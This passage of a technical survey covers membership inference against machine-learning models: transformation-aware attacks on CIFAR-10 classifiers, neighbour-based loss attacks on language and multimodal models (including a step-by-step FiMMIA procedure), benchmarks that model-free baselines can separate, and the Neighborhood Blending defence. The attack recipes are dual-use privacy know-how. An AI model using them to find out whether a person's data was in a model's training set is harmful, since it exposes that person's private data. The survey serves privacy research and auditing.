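The earlier attacks used neighbours to learn about the original, whereas this one classifies the neighbour itself. The right answer depends on which changes preserve meaning. Chen and colleagues admit that this is subjective and restrict themselves to common changes of limited size. If a training picture and a new picture become identical after transformation, they count the result as a member, because it still reveals information about the training picture.

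The definition matters because existing attacks often miss transformed members. The simplest fix is to transform the shadow model's data in the same way before choosing the threshold. In a second method, the attacker searches for the smallest reverse transformation, such as a rotation back, that brings the target's loss below a set level. Transformed members should need a smaller reversal than transformed non-members.

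The table shows the attack accuracy on CIFAR-10. On untransformed pictures, the loss attack scored 80.5% and the label-only attack 76.3%.

| Transformation | Loss attack | Label-only attack | Loss attack, new threshold | Reversing the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 74.1% | 71.6% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| Rotation, up to 10 degrees | 69.5% | 68.5% | 71.7% | 78.7% |
| Rotation, up to 30 degrees | 59.0% | 59.3% | 61.3% | 77.1% |
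| Shift, 3 pixels left and up | 51.6% | 54.8% | 54.5% | 67.0% |
| Shift, 7 pixels left and up | 50.0% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% |

Reversal helps most with rotations, where the attacker only has to find an angle. It barely helps with compression, which destroys detail that no search can restore. Reversal also requires the target's scores. Chen and colleagues report results for the best of several loss-level settings, so a real attacker might do slightly worse. Still, an auditor who tests only exact copies and finds nothing could be wrong to declare the training data safe.

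### From class labels to the loss of a language model

A language model that writes free text has no fixed set of classes, so the attacker can't count how often the neighbours keep the same class. Most attacks use the model's loss instead, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. A training text should have a lower loss than slightly altered versions of it. If a text has a loss of 2.1 and its neighbours average 2.9, the model gives the exact wording a much higher probability, perhaps because the text was in its training data. A loss of 2.6 against an average of 2.8 is weaker evidence that the model was trained on the text.

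Mozaffari and Marathe (2024), in *Semantic Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Models*, trained a neural network to judge whether a text was in a language model's training data, using the model's behaviour on altered versions of the text and the meanings of the texts. On Wikipedia text and Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the attack reached an AUC of 67.4%, compared with 58.9% for the next best attack. At that AUC, the attack still ranks a random text from outside the training data above a random text from inside it about a third of the time.

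Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, extended the method to models that also take pictures, video or sound:

1. Make 24 neighbours of the text, six by each of four techniques: masking words and letting another model fill the gaps, deleting random tokens (words or pieces of words), duplicating, and swapping random tokens. In their experiments, the picture, video or sound stays the same.
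2. Use an embedding network to turn the original and each neighbour into a vector, and take the difference, Δe.
3. Compute the target's loss on the original and on each neighbour, and take the difference, ΔL.
4. Give each pair (ΔL, Δe) to a trained detector, which returns a probability of membership, and average the 24 probabilities.

Only the first technique does much to produce sensible text, despite the word "semantic" in the paper's title. Random deletions and swaps can change the meaning, but this matters less here than in a robustness test, because the attacker compares losses and doesn't count a changed answer as an error.

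### Benchmarks that need no model

Membership tests need known members and non-members. Researchers can rarely split a large model's training data themselves, so they often take the two groups from different periods or sources. If the members are articles from before 2020 and the non-members are newer, a program can separate them by looking for recent dates and names, without querying the model. Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that such programs beat the best attacks on common text benchmarks.

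Emelyanov and colleagues repeated the test on newer benchmarks and added images. Their baseline is a simple classifier that uses features of the data, such as image textures, and no information from the target model. Its AUC should be about 50% if members and non-members came from the same source.

| Benchmark | Best reported attack | Baseline without the model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
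| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 64.0% | 57.7% |
| VL-MIA-Text, 64 tokens | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| VL-MIA-Flickr (images) | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E (images) | 84.0% | 99.9% |

A high baseline doesn't prove that an attack exploits the same differences, but it means the benchmark can't rule that out. Of the image sets tested, only LAION-MI was mostly free of this problem. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best reported attack on it found 2.4% of the members, and the baseline found 1.1%.

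The objection applies to recent results too. In *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that label-only attacks can't be applied directly to models that generate free text. They ask the model to describe a picture and measure how well the description fits, on the theory that models describe memorized pictures more accurately. Their attack scored an AUC of 0.821 on VL-MIA-Flickr, where the baseline above scored 0.991. The member pictures might simply be easier to describe. Mozaffari and Marathe's 67.4% also needs a baseline on the same texts before we can attribute it to memorization, especially since their attack uses the texts' content, which could reveal a difference in topic.

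Emelyanov and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting each of 18 data sets at random and by training the detector on pairs of models, one fine-tuned on the data and the other never trained on it. Each neighbour therefore appears twice in the detector's training data, with the same Δe but opposite labels, so the detector has to use the loss to tell the two apart.

The detector had an AUC between 96.2% and 99.7% when trained and tested on the same image model. It was less reliable on image models not used in its training, with AUCs from 65.8% to 99.5%. The paper states that every score exceeds 65%, but its tables include 53.6% for one pair of video models and 61.3% for one pair of audio models.

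These scores are for models that had just been fine-tuned on the data being tested, through a small set of added parameters. Finding one text among all of a model's original training data is probably much harder, and Emelyanov and colleagues leave that to future work. The method also requires access to the loss, which many commercial services don't provide. It took about ten hours on one graphics processor for each data set.

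FiMMIA is meant mainly for finding test questions that have leaked into a model's training data. The FiMMIA paper compares it with MM-DETECT, another leak detector, on three English data sets and four models, and describes the two as almost entirely in agreement. If we count a data set as leaked when FiMMIA flags more than 10% of it, the two agree in 7 of the 12 cases. Two detectors that flagged the same numbers of cases at random would agree in about 6.

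### Hiding a query among training examples

*Neighborhood Blending* (Zafar, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses neighbours to defend against membership inference. Its neighbours are other training records, not changed copies of the query. For each query, the defence finds the training records that the classifier puts in the same class, draws about five at random, favouring the closest, and returns the average of their scores instead of the query's own. Members and non-members then get similar scores. The predicted label never changes, because the drawn records all have the same top class as the query and so does their average.

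The defence therefore costs no classification accuracy, but it makes the confidence scores less accurate. The table shows this for random forests.

| Data | Attack accuracy before | Attack accuracy after | Average change in the top class's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping) | 97.9% | 51.3% | 0.25 |
| Location-30 (places visited) | 89.5% | 49.2% | 0.31 |
| Nursery (school applications) | 66.7% | 53.7% | 0.08 |

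A change of 0.31 could turn a score of 0.95 into 0.64, which matters if someone uses the score to decide whether to check a prediction. Differentially private training affects the predictions themselves. On Purchase-10, a version of the shopping data with ten classes, it lowered a neural network's test accuracy from 92.7% to 49.8% with ε = 65 and to 79.9% with ε = 205. Blending was less effective on pictures, lowering attack accuracy only from 70.7% to 61.8% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

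Zafar and colleagues tested attacks that use the scores, but none that use only labels. Blending doesn't change any labels, so a label-only attacker gets the same answers whether or not the defence is used. The undefended Purchase-10 network was right on 100% of its training data and 92.7% of its test data, so the gap attack alone would score about 53.7%. Querying noisy copies could raise that score further, but it is already higher than the 50.4% Zafar and colleagues report for a score-based attack on a defended network trained on the same data.
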